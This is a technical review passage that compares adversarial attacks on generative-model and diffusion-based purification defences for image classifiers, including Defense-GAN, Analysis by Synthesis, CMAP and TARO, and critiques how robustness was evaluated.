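| Analysis by Synthesis | 32 | 1.95 | 2.67 |

Against Defense-GAN with the shortest code, BPDA needed a change twice as large. Its disadvantage shrank as the code got longer, because a generator with a longer code can reproduce more of the input, which makes the assumption $g(x)\approx x$ more accurate. The flat-range calculation predicts the same trend but greatly overstates the size of the effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that BPDA had looked strong in the earlier tests partly because the generator in those tests used a code of 128 numbers.

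A robustness figure from BPDA can therefore be too high by a factor that depends on the generator. A defender who switched from 32 latent numbers to 8 would see the average change required by BPDA rise from 3.57 to 5.80, and might conclude that the shorter code improved robustness. Under the trajectory attack, the same switch raises the average by only 0.09.

The trajectory attack also took less computation. For each change to the image, it ran 150 search steps against Defense-GAN, while BPDA ran 300. A third attack, NES, estimates gradients from the defence's outputs alone, by adding random noise to the image many times and measuring how the output changes. It needed 50 searches of 300 steps for each change. Each attack made 75 changes per run, so the totals were 11,250 search steps for the trajectory attack, 22,500 for BPDA and about 1.1 million for NES. But the trajectory attack needed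 fewer steps than BPDA because of the encoder's starting codes, which BPDA could presumably use too, so its smaller changes to the image are better evidence for the method itself.

Chen and colleagues plotted accuracy for only 100 images on each dataset, and with two classes an attacker has only one wrong label to aim for. They compared the trajectory attack with BPDA and NES. They did not compare it with the attack by Jalal and colleagues, so it is unclear which of the two would do better against Defense-GAN under equal conditions.

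They also looked at what the search returned after successful attacks. Many of the images were ambiguous and belonged to neither class. A connected range has to contain such images, and the attack reached them without being designed to target them. Penalizing codes that did not look like draws from a Gaussian did not keep the search away from these images. Despite this, Chen and colleagues judged Defense-GAN's protection to be comparable to that of adversarial training.

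### Attacking a classifier that has no separate network

Analysis by Synthesis gives an attacker no separate classifier to differentiate, so Schott and colleagues built an attack for their own defence, called Latent Descent. At each step, it runs the searches, finds the best-fitting wrong class, and moves the image 1% of the way towards that class's reconstruction:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.99\,x_t + 0.01\,G_c(z_c^*).$$

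If the reconstruction stayed the same, the image would be halfway to it after 69 steps. Once the label changes, the attack searches between the last two images for the exact point where it changes. It then searches along the line back to the original for the smallest change that still changes the label.

Latent Descent was not the strongest attack tested. The table gives results for the main version of the defence on MNIST, with changes to the images measured by Euclidean distance. The median is the size of change that fools the defence on half the images.

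| Attack | Median change | Accuracy at a budget of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Descent | 2.7 | 85% |
| Boundary Attack, which uses only final labels | 2.6 | 83% |
| DeepFool with estimated gradients | 2.4 | 83% |
| Best attack for each image | 2.3 | 80% |

A second version of the defence rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying. Its accuracy was 97% against Latent Descent at the same budget, but only 39% against the best attack for each image. An evaluation that used only this custom attack would have missed most of the failures.

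Schott and colleagues admit that their model prevents the calculation of gradients, which might give it an unfair advantage. They instead estimated gradients numerically by changing one pixel at a time and measuring the effect. Estimating a single gradient this way takes hundreds of searches for a digit image with 784 pixels.

The obstacle is smaller than it sounds, however. The class score in Analysis by Synthesis is the minimised error itself, and at an exact minimum a small shift of the code does not change the error. The attacker can therefore hold the codes fixed when differentiating. If the correct class is $y$, the wrong class is $c$, and one ignores the penalty on long codes, which does not depend on the pixels, the difference between the two squared distances falls fastest when the image moves in the direction

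$$G_c(z_c^*) - G_y(z_y^*).$$

Computing this direction requires only the two reconstructions, which the defence already produces. Latent Descent instead moves from the current image towards $G_c(z_c^*)$. The two directions are nearly the same as long as the correct class's generator reproduces the current image well. This shortcut does not work against Defense-GAN, because its label comes from a separate classifier and depends on where the latent code moves.

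In the two-class tests, Chen and colleagues used Latent Descent as the BPDA-type attack on Analysis by Synthesis. The trajectory attack needed changes 21% to 27% smaller than Latent Descent did, but this does not necessarily mean that Analysis by Synthesis is less robust than Schott and colleagues had reported. With 8 latent numbers, the trajectory attack needed an average change of 2.43. Schott and colleagues, taking the best of their attacks for each image, had found a median of 2.3 on all ten digits. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the tests used different networks and different numbers of classes.

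The trajectory attack showed that longer codes made Analysis by Synthesis easier to fool. With codes of 8 numbers, the generator for 3s reproduced 5s badly, as the defence requires, but with 32 numbers it could draw a decent 5. Chen and colleagues tried restricting the search to codes that were common in the training data, but robustness did not improve noticeably. They suggest choosing the code length more carefully, so that each generator is just flexible enough to draw its own class.

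### Sending the search to the wrong place

All the attacks so far aim at a wrong label, but an attacker can also try to make the search fail, without knowing anything about the classifier. The best evidence comes from work on protecting photographs from editing. Someone who wants to edit a stranger's photograph can search for its latent code, change the code to alter the hair or expression, and generate a new picture. *UnGANable* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to alter photographs slightly before posting them online, so that such a search finds the code of a different-looking person. The paper calls the altered photographs cloaked images.

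The cloaking method faces the same obstacle as other attacks, because gradients through the search are impractical to compute. Like BPDA, it uses a substitute, in this case an encoder trained to recover the random codes from which images were generated. The method then alters the photograph to move the encoder's code as far as possible from the code that a real search found for the original. At the same time, it pushes apart the features that ResNet-18, a pretrained image classifier, computes for the original and altered photographs. A limit on the largest change to any pixel keeps the cloak hard to see.

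The main tests ran a 500-step search on StyleGANv2, which generates realistic faces from codes of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues judged success by how often a face-recognition program found the same person in the original image and the one the search returned. They began with 500 generated faces that the search could reconstruct without a cloak. The program still matched 86% of them at a max-norm budget of 0.01, and 15.6% at a budget of 0.1. Some of the changes were visible at the larger budget.

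A weaker version of the cloak uses only the ResNet-18 features and needs no knowledge of the generator or the search. At a budget of 0.05, which Li and colleagues describe as imperceptible, it left these matching rates:

| Faces | Search from a random code | Search from an encoder's code |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 47.4% | 60.6% |
| Real photographs | 7.2% | 19.1% |

The search was much easier to misdirect on real photographs, even though Li and colleagues had picked the 200 that it reconstructed best. This is the more worrying result for a defence, because its legitimate inputs are real images.

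Raising the limit on search steps to as many as 5,000 increased the matching rate a little, but most of the gain came within the first 1,000 steps for random starts and the first 100 for searches that started from an encoder's code. Blurring the photograph slightly before the search also helped a little. Adding random noise to mask the cloak made the results worse, as did retraining the encoder on a mixture that included cloaked images.

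The choice of starting code was another weakness. When Li and colleagues started the search from a code of all zeros, the error hardly fell. They exploited this in searches that start from an encoder's output, by designing cloaks that push that output towards zero. The cloaks were considerably more effective when the attacker knew the encoder. In MimicGAN, however, starting near zero made the search faster and more stable, so the effect must depend on the generator or the objective.

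These experiments are relevant to projection defences because they show that small changes to an input can ruin a search that works well on the unaltered image, even when the attacker knows nothing about the generator. They do not measure how often such a defence would give a wrong label, since a search can return a different woman's face and still lead a gender classifier to the right answer. The searches also differ from Defense-GAN's, which minimises only pixel distance. They minimised a mixture of pixel distance and differences between the features of another network, VGG-16, which gives an attacker a neural network to fool.

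### Whether secret starting points help

An attacker can misdirect a descent more easily if they know where it starts. In the parabola example, suppose the descent starts at $z=-0.05$. For the input $(0.2,\,2)$, the top of the ridge is at −0.067, so the descent goes right and finds the nearest image. If the attacker shifts the input by 0.06 to $(0.14,\,2)$, the top of the ridge moves to −0.047, and the same start now leads to the left arm, although the nearest image is still on the right.

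The same change has almost no effect when the search begins from a random start that the attacker does not know. The chance that a standard normal draw falls to the left of the ridge rises from 47.3% to 48.1%, and with ten starts a wrong result remains very unlikely. So in principle, keeping the start secret can protect the path of a descent, at least when many of the possible starts lead to the right place.

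Samangouei and colleagues found little sign of this in practice. Their white-box attacker knew every starting point, and they report that accuracy did not change much when they withheld this information. However, their attack barely worked even with full knowledge, so hiding the starting points could hardly have weakened it much, whether or not they matter. Only an attack that successfully exploits the starting points could show how much hiding them helps.

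Secrecy offers less protection against attacks that target where the search ends. Jalal and colleagues' method looks for a whole neighbourhood of generated images that the classifier mislabels. It doesn't use the search's starting points, so keeping them secret wouldn't affect it. Athalye and colleagues found a similar weakness in other random defences. One of these, by Cihang Xie and colleagues, randomly resized each photograph and padded its edges. Xie and colleagues called an attack on a larger set of these changes "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack, which averaged over a small fixed set of resizings, left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to zero with EOT, which averages over the full distribution.

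The defender can either draw new starts for every input or choose secret ones once and keep them. New starts let an attacker submit the same image repeatedly until one attempt succeeds. An adversarial image that works only 5% of the time has a 51% chance of working at least once in 14 attempts:

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51.$$

If the search always starts from the same latent points, it gives the same answer for the same image, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. But stable answers also make it easier for an attacker to learn about the defence by submitting slightly different images and watching for the label to change. The Boundary Attack works this way and uses no gradients, and it did slightly better than Latent Descent against Analysis by Synthesis.

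## The same search with consistency and diffusion models

Projecting images with a GAN greatly reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy, even on clean images. Several recent defences replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which reproduces photographs much better.

A diffusion model is a network that removes noise. Training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of a real image and teaches the network $D$ to estimate the original from the noisy version. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually over many steps. In one version, only the starting noise is random, so each noise image leads along a fixed path to a single picture. A consistency model, which Yang Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns to jump from any point on such a path to its end, so it needs only one pass to turn noise into a picture.

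Defenders use these models in three quite different ways:

- DiffPure, by Weili Nie and colleagues (2022), adds a fixed amount of noise to the input and then removes it. The added noise is meant to drown the perturbation. DiffPure makes one trip there and back, and never searches for the image closest to the input.
- CMAP searches for latent codes whose generated images resemble the input, as Defense-GAN does.
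- ScoreOpt, LM, AAOpt and TARO have no latent code. They start from the input image and change its pixels step by step, using the diffusion model to judge which changes make it more like a real image.

### CMAP: a search over noise images

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, use a consistency model as the generator $G$. Its latent code is a noise image the same size as the picture, or 3,072 numbers for CIFAR-10. Arjovsky and Bottou's proof that a generator's range takes up no volume assumes the code is shorter than the image, so it does not apply. $G$ may therefore be able to produce nearly any image, including attacked ones. Zhang and colleagues accept this and warn that too many steps can make the generated image identical to the adversarial input.

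CMAP therefore relies on its objective to keep the perturbation out. It searches for $K$ codes together and minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\|G(z_i)-x\|_1-\alpha\,\mathrm{SSIM}(G(z_i),x)\Big)+\beta\Big(\|m\|_2^2+\|s-80\|_2^2\Big).$$

The first term adds up the absolute pixel differences. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images. In the penalty, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $K$ codes at each position. The consistency model starts from noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 80, so the penalty favors codes that resemble a sample of that noise.

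Because the penalty applies to the group of codes and not to single codes, it also keeps the codes apart. If they all converged on the same noise image, $s$ would be zero everywhere and the penalty would be heavy. This is useful because, if only one code reproduces the attacked image exactly, at most one member of the group can reach it.

Without the penalty, accuracy under attack rises to a peak during the search and then falls steeply, much as Defense-GAN's accuracy on attacked digits fell after too many steps. With a suitable $\beta$ it stays level. A heavier penalty costs clean accuracy, as these CIFAR-10 results show:

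| Penalty weight, $\beta$ | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.5% | 65.1% |
| 0.0005 | 88.7% | 74.6% |
| 0.002 | 80.7% | 71.2% |

On CIFAR-10, CMAP runs 200 steps from ten codes, as Defense-GAN does by default. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, it runs 300 steps from five codes. Defense-GAN keeps only the image closest to the input, whereas CMAP classifies all the images and takes a vote. Voting raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.1% to 88.7%, and accuracy under attack from 69.9% to 74.6%, compared with picking one of the ten images at random. Zhang and colleagues did not compare voting with keeping only the closest image.

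They measured accuracy on 500 images at a time, using PGD with 200 steps and 20 random runs per gradient. The max-norm budget was 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet-100.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.3% | 48.3% | 58.4% | 28.6% |
| CMAP | 88.7% | 74.6% | 61.9% | 39.9% |
| CMAP with a VAE | 92.8% | 58.8% | 68.2% | 43.6% |
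| CMAP with a GAN | 45.8% | 40.8% | not tested | not tested |

The GAN's 45.8% on clean images is close to the 44% that Lin and colleagues found for Defense-GAN, so Defense-GAN's trouble with CIFAR-10 does seem to come largely from its generator. But the consistency model isn't essential, since a VAE did better on ImageNet-100. Even there, CMAP lowered accuracy on clean images by about 17 points from the undefended classifier's 78.6%.

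### How hard the attacks on CMAP were

The PGD attack in that table took its gradients from a process in which a diffusion model adds noise to the image and removes it again, rather than differentiating through CMAP's search. DiffPure works this way, so the attack matches it fairly closely, but it matches CMAP much less closely. The comparison between the two therefore favours CMAP.

Zhang and colleagues set the noise level of this substitute process to 0.3, at which the attack fooled the complete defence on 23.8% of CIFAR-10 images. At 0.4 it fooled the defence on 28.0%. They preferred 0.3 because it balanced success against the defence with success against the bare classifier, but a test of the defence only needs to measure success against the defence.

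The results for AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, are harder to believe. CMAP's accuracy was 78.7% at a budget of 8/255 and 80.7% at 16/255, while DiffPure's fell from 64.9% to 21.4%. CMAP's accuracy hardly changed when the budget doubled, which suggests that the attack had no useful gradient to follow, as with Jalal and colleagues' pair-trained classifier.

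The paper does include an attack built for CMAP, which Zhang and colleagues call the consistency-disruption attack:

1. Run CMAP's search on the clean image to get the usual group of codes.
2. Keep changing the codes for up to 1,000 more steps, with an extra term in the objective that rewards the classifier's mistakes on the generated images.
3. Move each generated image back inside the perturbation budget before the classifier receives it.
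4. Submit the resulting images to the full defence, and count a success if any one of them gets a wrong label.

This attack takes gradients through the generator and the classifier but not through the defender's search. Athalye and colleagues' Evaluation A did the same and failed against the real Defense-GAN.

Step 3 probably weakens the attack further. After a PGD attack, CMAP's output on CIFAR-10 had a mean squared error of 0.0101 relative to the original image, or a typical error of about 0.10 per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about three times the attacker's budget of 0.031. Forcing a generated image to within that budget of the original would then undo most of the generator's changes, and the result would no longer lie in the generator's range.

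At its most effective setting, the purpose-built attack reduced accuracy to 68% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on ImageNet-100 under the max-norm budgets. On ImageNet-100 it was weaker than ordinary PGD, which reduced accuracy to 39.9%. The accuracies reported for the purpose-built attack are all whole percentages, which suggests a test on about 100 images.

All these figures come from the group that designed CMAP. Zhang and colleagues leave further white-box attacks on such defences to future work, and none of the evaluations discussed below includes CMAP.

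### Searching over the image itself

A denoiser can guide a search without any latent code because its output shows the way to more probable images. For a noisy image $y$,

$$D(y,\sigma)=y+\sigma^2\,\nabla_y\log p_\sigma(y),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the probability density of real images after adding noise of size $\sigma$. Moving from $y$ towards $D(y,\sigma)$ therefore climbs that density. The general recipe is to look for an image that is probable under the diffusion model and also close to the input.

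ScoreOpt, by Boya Zhang and colleagues (2023), and LM, by Huanran Chen and colleagues (2024), both climb in this way. AAOpt (2025) adds a second network that has learned what perturbations look like from generated attacks. This network helps separate the perturbation from the picture, but it makes the defence depend on the attacks in its training data.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, build on AAOpt, which is also their work. Their starting point is that a single noise level forces an awkward choice. With little noise, the denoiser keeps the details of the image and some of the perturbation too. With a lot of noise, it removes the perturbation but blurs the features that identify the object. TARO uses both levels at every step. It adds a small amount of noise to the current image and denoises it to get a fine estimate $u_f$, does the same with more noise to get a coarse estimate $u_c$,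 and combines them:

$$u = u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c).$$

The image then moves slightly towards $u$. The basic version has no term that pulls the image back to the input, so the input influences the result only as the starting point. The number of steps has to stay small, and TARO takes 20 on CIFAR-10. The first step adds noise of 0.25 for the fine estimate and about 0.71 for the coarse one, and both shrink to zero by the end.

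With $\gamma=1.4$, the usual setting, the target goes beyond the fine estimate. Suppose a pixel's true value is 0.80, the coarse estimate has blurred it to 0.70 and the fine one gives 0.77. The target is $0.70+1.4\times0.07\approx0.80$, which is right. But if the coarse estimate is correct at 0.80 and the attack has pushed the fine one to 0.86, the target becomes 0.88, and the step increases the error. The best $\gamma$ depends on which of these errors is more common. Under a max-norm attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 74% at $\gamma=0.5$, 87% at 1.5 and only 56% at 3, where clean accuracy was still 91%.

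TARO-2 is the version with two noise levels. TARO-2-AA adds AAOpt's perturbation model. The "agreement term" in the table below penalises differences between the fine and coarse estimates. The PGD budgets are 8/255 in the max norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, and the BPDA budget is 8/255.

| Defence, CIFAR-10 | PGD, max norm | PGD, Euclidean | BPDA, max norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained classifier listed | 66.0% | 86.1% | not listed |
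| DiffPure | 51.3% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| ScoreOpt, better version | 65.6% | 84.9% | 90.1% |
| AAOpt | 85.1% | 86.4% | 91.4% |
| TARO-2 | 88.3% | 69.2% | 88.9% |
| TARO-2 with agreement term | not listed | 89.0% | not listed |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.9% | 88.2% | 92.5% |

The adversarially trained classifiers date from 2020 and 2021 and use the same network design as the others. In a separate comparison with a larger network, an adversarially trained classifier from 2023 reached 72.5% accuracy under the max-norm attack. The BPDA column is the least informative, because BPDA left DiffPure with 81% accuracy while PGD with better gradients left it with 51%.

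TARO-2's results under the two PGD attacks are difficult to reconcile. Its accuracy is 88.3% under the max-norm attack but about 69% under the Euclidean one. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute the weak Euclidean result to smoother changes, spread over more of the image. But a change of length 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 values, moves each by only 0.009, well inside the max-norm budget of 0.031. An attacker with the max-norm budget could therefore use the same changes and should do at least as much damage. Unless the successful Euclidean changes had a few large peaks, the 88.3% is too high, and a more thorough max-norm attack would lower it to about 69% or below.

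### Gradients through the inner loop

The way the input enters the search likely explains why the attack missed something. A search over the image starts from the input, and unrolling it gives the input's effect on the result as a product of factors $I-\eta H_t$, one per step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the defender's objective.

PyTorch, the usual software for such experiments, drops these second derivatives by default because it treats an inner gradient as a constant. Every factor then becomes $I$, and the attack receives only the classifier's gradient at the purified image, as in the simplest form of BPDA. Someone who runs AutoAttack on the full pipeline may wrongly believe that the attack has differentiated through all of it.

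Wesego and Rooshenas show how much omitting second derivatives can matter, using CLIPure, a 2025 defence by Mingkun Zhang and colleagues that also optimises at test time. Its two versions had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Both fell to 0.0% when the attack's gradient included the second derivatives. Averaging over many random runs does not fix the mistake, because every run omits the same part of the gradient. Wesego and Rooshenas add that this result does not show that every defence of this type would fail.

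For a search over latent codes, the same mistake removes the gradient with respect to the input. CMAP and Defense-GAN start from random codes, so the input affects the search only through the gradient of the loss. If the program treats that gradient as a constant, the final code appears not to depend on the input. Zhang and colleagues present something similar as a strength, arguing that ordinary white-box attacks cannot easily reach the search because the codes start as independent noise. But the final code does depend on the input, and Chen and colleagues recovered this dependence for GANs from the last few steps of the descent.

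CMAP's loss would complicate that attack. The gradient of an absolute difference depends only on the difference's sign, so a small change to a pixel usually doesn't change the gradient. Exact differentiation would therefore capture the input's influence only through the SSIM term, which has a weight of 2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on ImageNet-100. An attacker could get round this by running the real search in the forward pass and using squared differences to compute gradients.

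TARO's main PGD results also rest on incomplete gradients. The attack took 20 steps, far short of the several thousand that Athalye and colleagues ask for, and approximated the whole purification with a single step when computing gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas ran a stricter test on 128 images, using AutoAttack with gradients through the full search:

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack, full gradients |
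|---|---|---|
| ScoreOpt | 89.8% | 74.2% |
| AAOpt | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| TARO-2 | 90.6% | 71.1% |
| TARO-2-AA | 91.0% | 87.5% |

TARO-2 scored 17 points less here than under the main max-norm attack, and less than ScoreOpt. The test's description omits the norm and the budget, so the drop only roughly measures the weakness that the approximation had hidden. AAOpt and TARO-2-AA held up much better, which suggests that the learned model of perturbations adds more security than the second noise level does. With 128 images, though, a two-point difference between AAOpt and TARO-2-AA means little.

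### What independent evaluators found

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine published defences that adapt to each input, mostly by running an optimisation. None searches a GAN's latent codes, but they raise the same difficulties for an attacker. The table compares each defence with the classifier it protects, which Croce and colleagues call the static model. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control.

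| Defence | Classifier alone | With the defence | Change, points | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 53.9% | 52.2% | −1.7 | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 0.0% | 5.6% | +5.6 | 59× |
| Hedge Defense | 63.0% | 61.0% | −2.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0.0 | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 0.0% | 3.7% | +3.7 | 518× |
| Single-step purification | 7.7% | 12.6% | +4.9 | 4× |
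| AID-Purifier | 49.3% | 43.8% | −5.5 | 40× |
| Reversal by contrastive loss | 59.4% | 58.4% | −1.0 | 407× |
| ADP | 0.0% | 33.7% | +33.7 | 176× |

Four defences made a robust classifier slightly worse. Only ADP, a forerunner of DiffPure, gave a large gain. It reached 33.7% robust accuracy, about half of what good adversarially trained classifiers already achieved with a single pass. The paper that introduced ADP had reported 69.7%.

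Croce and colleagues needed a different attack for almost every defence. For self-supervised purification, they averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images in the search, instead of using only the last one. Accuracy fell from a reported 51% to 3.7%. They also found a problem with testing defences on images that AutoAttack generated against the original classifier. AutoAttack returns an image unchanged when it fails to fool that classifier, so these tests may use mostly clean images.

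RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excluded models that optimise during inference, so a defender cannot look up a standard score for such methods. Croce and colleagues cite Defense-GAN and Analysis by Synthesis as examples of excluded methods.

The nine results do not apply directly to CMAP or TARO, but they give a reason to expect that figures from a defence's own designers will fall, particularly when the designers' attack relied on a substitute for the search. One result supports the CMAP experiments. When Zhang and colleagues ran their PGD attack on ADP, they measured 33.5%, almost exactly what Croce and colleagues had found. Their attack seems sound for defences that add and remove noise, but its soundness for a latent search is in doubt.

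### DiffBreak and attacks that transfer

DiffBreak, by Andre Kassis and colleagues (2025), attacks diffusion-based purification with smooth, low-frequency changes to the image. It limits these changes using a measure of how similar two images look to a person, rather than max-norm or Euclidean distance. Denoisers are good at removing fine grain, but they tend to keep smooth shifts in colour or shading because these look like part of a natural image.

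When Wesego and Rooshenas ran this attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0.0% with both DiffPure and a single denoising pass, but was 85.4% with AAOpt and 90.1% with TARO-2-AA. They used only 64 images in each of three trials because of the computation involved, and did not report the result for TARO-2 without the perturbation model. TARO-2-AA's accuracy was higher here than under ordinary PGD (86.9%), so it's hard to tell whether the defence resists smooth changes or the attack was poorly suited to it.

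They also tested the other two defences on the images that had defeated DiffPure, without further changes. AAOpt labelled 93.2% correctly and TARO-2-AA 94.7%, about the same as on clean images, so these particular adversarial images did not transfer.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found the opposite among simpler purifiers. Their attacker prepares images against a public purifier, then submits them to a different one without access to the second purifier's gradients or outputs. The public purifier was a diffusion model that used DDIM, a fast, deterministic denoising process. The eight targets were a mean filter, Gaussian noise followed by a filter, JPEG compression, DiffPure and four later diffusion-based purifiers. At a budget of only 4/255, the attack succeeded on average on 80.4% of the images that every system had classified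 correctly before the attack.

The attack was plain PGD with averaging over the purifier's randomness. Wang and colleagues kept it simple so that they could attribute the transfer to what the purifiers have in common rather than to a clever attack. They used a small perturbation budget for a similar reason, since a large perturbation can spoil an image for any classifier.

Full access to the classifier, which was the same for every purifier, helped the attacker. Wang and colleagues reply that this alone does not make attacks transfer between purifiers, because images prepared against weak purifiers did poorly against strong diffusion-based ones. The result still comes from tests in which the attacker knew the classifier and lacked only the purifier.

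If this holds more widely, keeping a purifier secret or switching at random between several would give little protection. It is not known whether it extends to a latent search. Wang and colleagues list Defense-GAN as a related defence but did not test it. Jalal and colleagues' work on Defense-GAN uses an attack aimed at the region around a generated image. Such an attack does not run the defender's search either, so some transfer between latent searches with similar generators would not be surprising.

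### What the newer searches cost

On CIFAR-10, CMAP takes as many steps as Defense-GAN, but each one runs a much larger network. Zhang and colleagues report these times per image:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 7.4 s | 40.9 s |
| CMAP, 2 codes | 19.0 s | 46.3 s |
| CMAP, 5 codes | 25.8 s | 63.2 s |
| CMAP, 10 codes | 35.4 s | 107.0 s |
| CMAP, 20 codes | 60.5 s | not tested |

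On CIFAR-10, going from two codes to ten less than doubles the time, because the codes are updated in parallel, as restarts are with a GAN. Using fewer codes therefore saves little time, and it lowers accuracy. Two codes give only 80.1% on clean images and 69.7% under attack. Going from ten codes to twenty adds 25 seconds without improving accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with a few codes and adding more only when their labels disagree. They recommend CMAP for uses such as medical diagnosis and security screening, where reliability matters more than speed.

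TARO needs far less computation. It treats the target $u$ as fixed while updating the image, so the basic version doesn't have to backpropagate through the denoiser. Twenty steps with two noise levels take 40 forward passes. Wesego and Rooshenas measured 1.38 seconds for five steps on a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images on an A100 GPU, which works out at about 0.04 seconds per image for 20 steps. But their main tests used 20 random runs of the defence for each image, which raises the time to about 0.9 seconds per image.

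A purifier that denoises only once is even faster on large photographs. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports about 0.1 seconds per ImageNet image. CMAP with five codes takes about 600 times as long on much smaller images, though an unknown part of that gap comes from differences in hardware and batching.

Another way to save time is to stop the search as soon as an image seems clean. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this to clean training photographs rather than to defend a classifier. Stable Diffusion is a widely used image generator that people can retrain on their own photographs, and adversarial changes to those photographs spoil the retrained model. The paper's method, UDAP, removes these changes before training.

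UDAP encodes the photograph as a latent code, runs the diffusion process forwards to add noise and backwards to remove it, and decodes the result. It then adjusts the code to reduce the squared distance between this reconstruction and the photograph. The distance is a fairly good sign of an attack. In the examples that Zheng and colleagues show, it averaged 0.004 for clean images and between 0.034 and 0.669 for three kinds of attacked images. UDAP stops adjusting the code when the distance falls below a threshold, then decodes it. Clean photographs reach the threshold quickly, and stopping there makes the method about twice as fast overall.

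In a test with celebrity faces and an attack called PID, a face detector found no face in 87% of the pictures generated by a model trained on the attacked photographs. Cleaning the photographs before training reduced this to 14% with UDAP and 24% with DiffPure. The rate was 9% for a model trained on unattacked photographs.

A latent search in front of a classifier could use the same rule instead of running a fixed number of steps. This would save the most time on clean images, which presumably make up most of a deployed classifier's input. But an attacker who knew the threshold could look for a perturbation that already falls below it, and the search would then stop at once and leave the perturbation in place.
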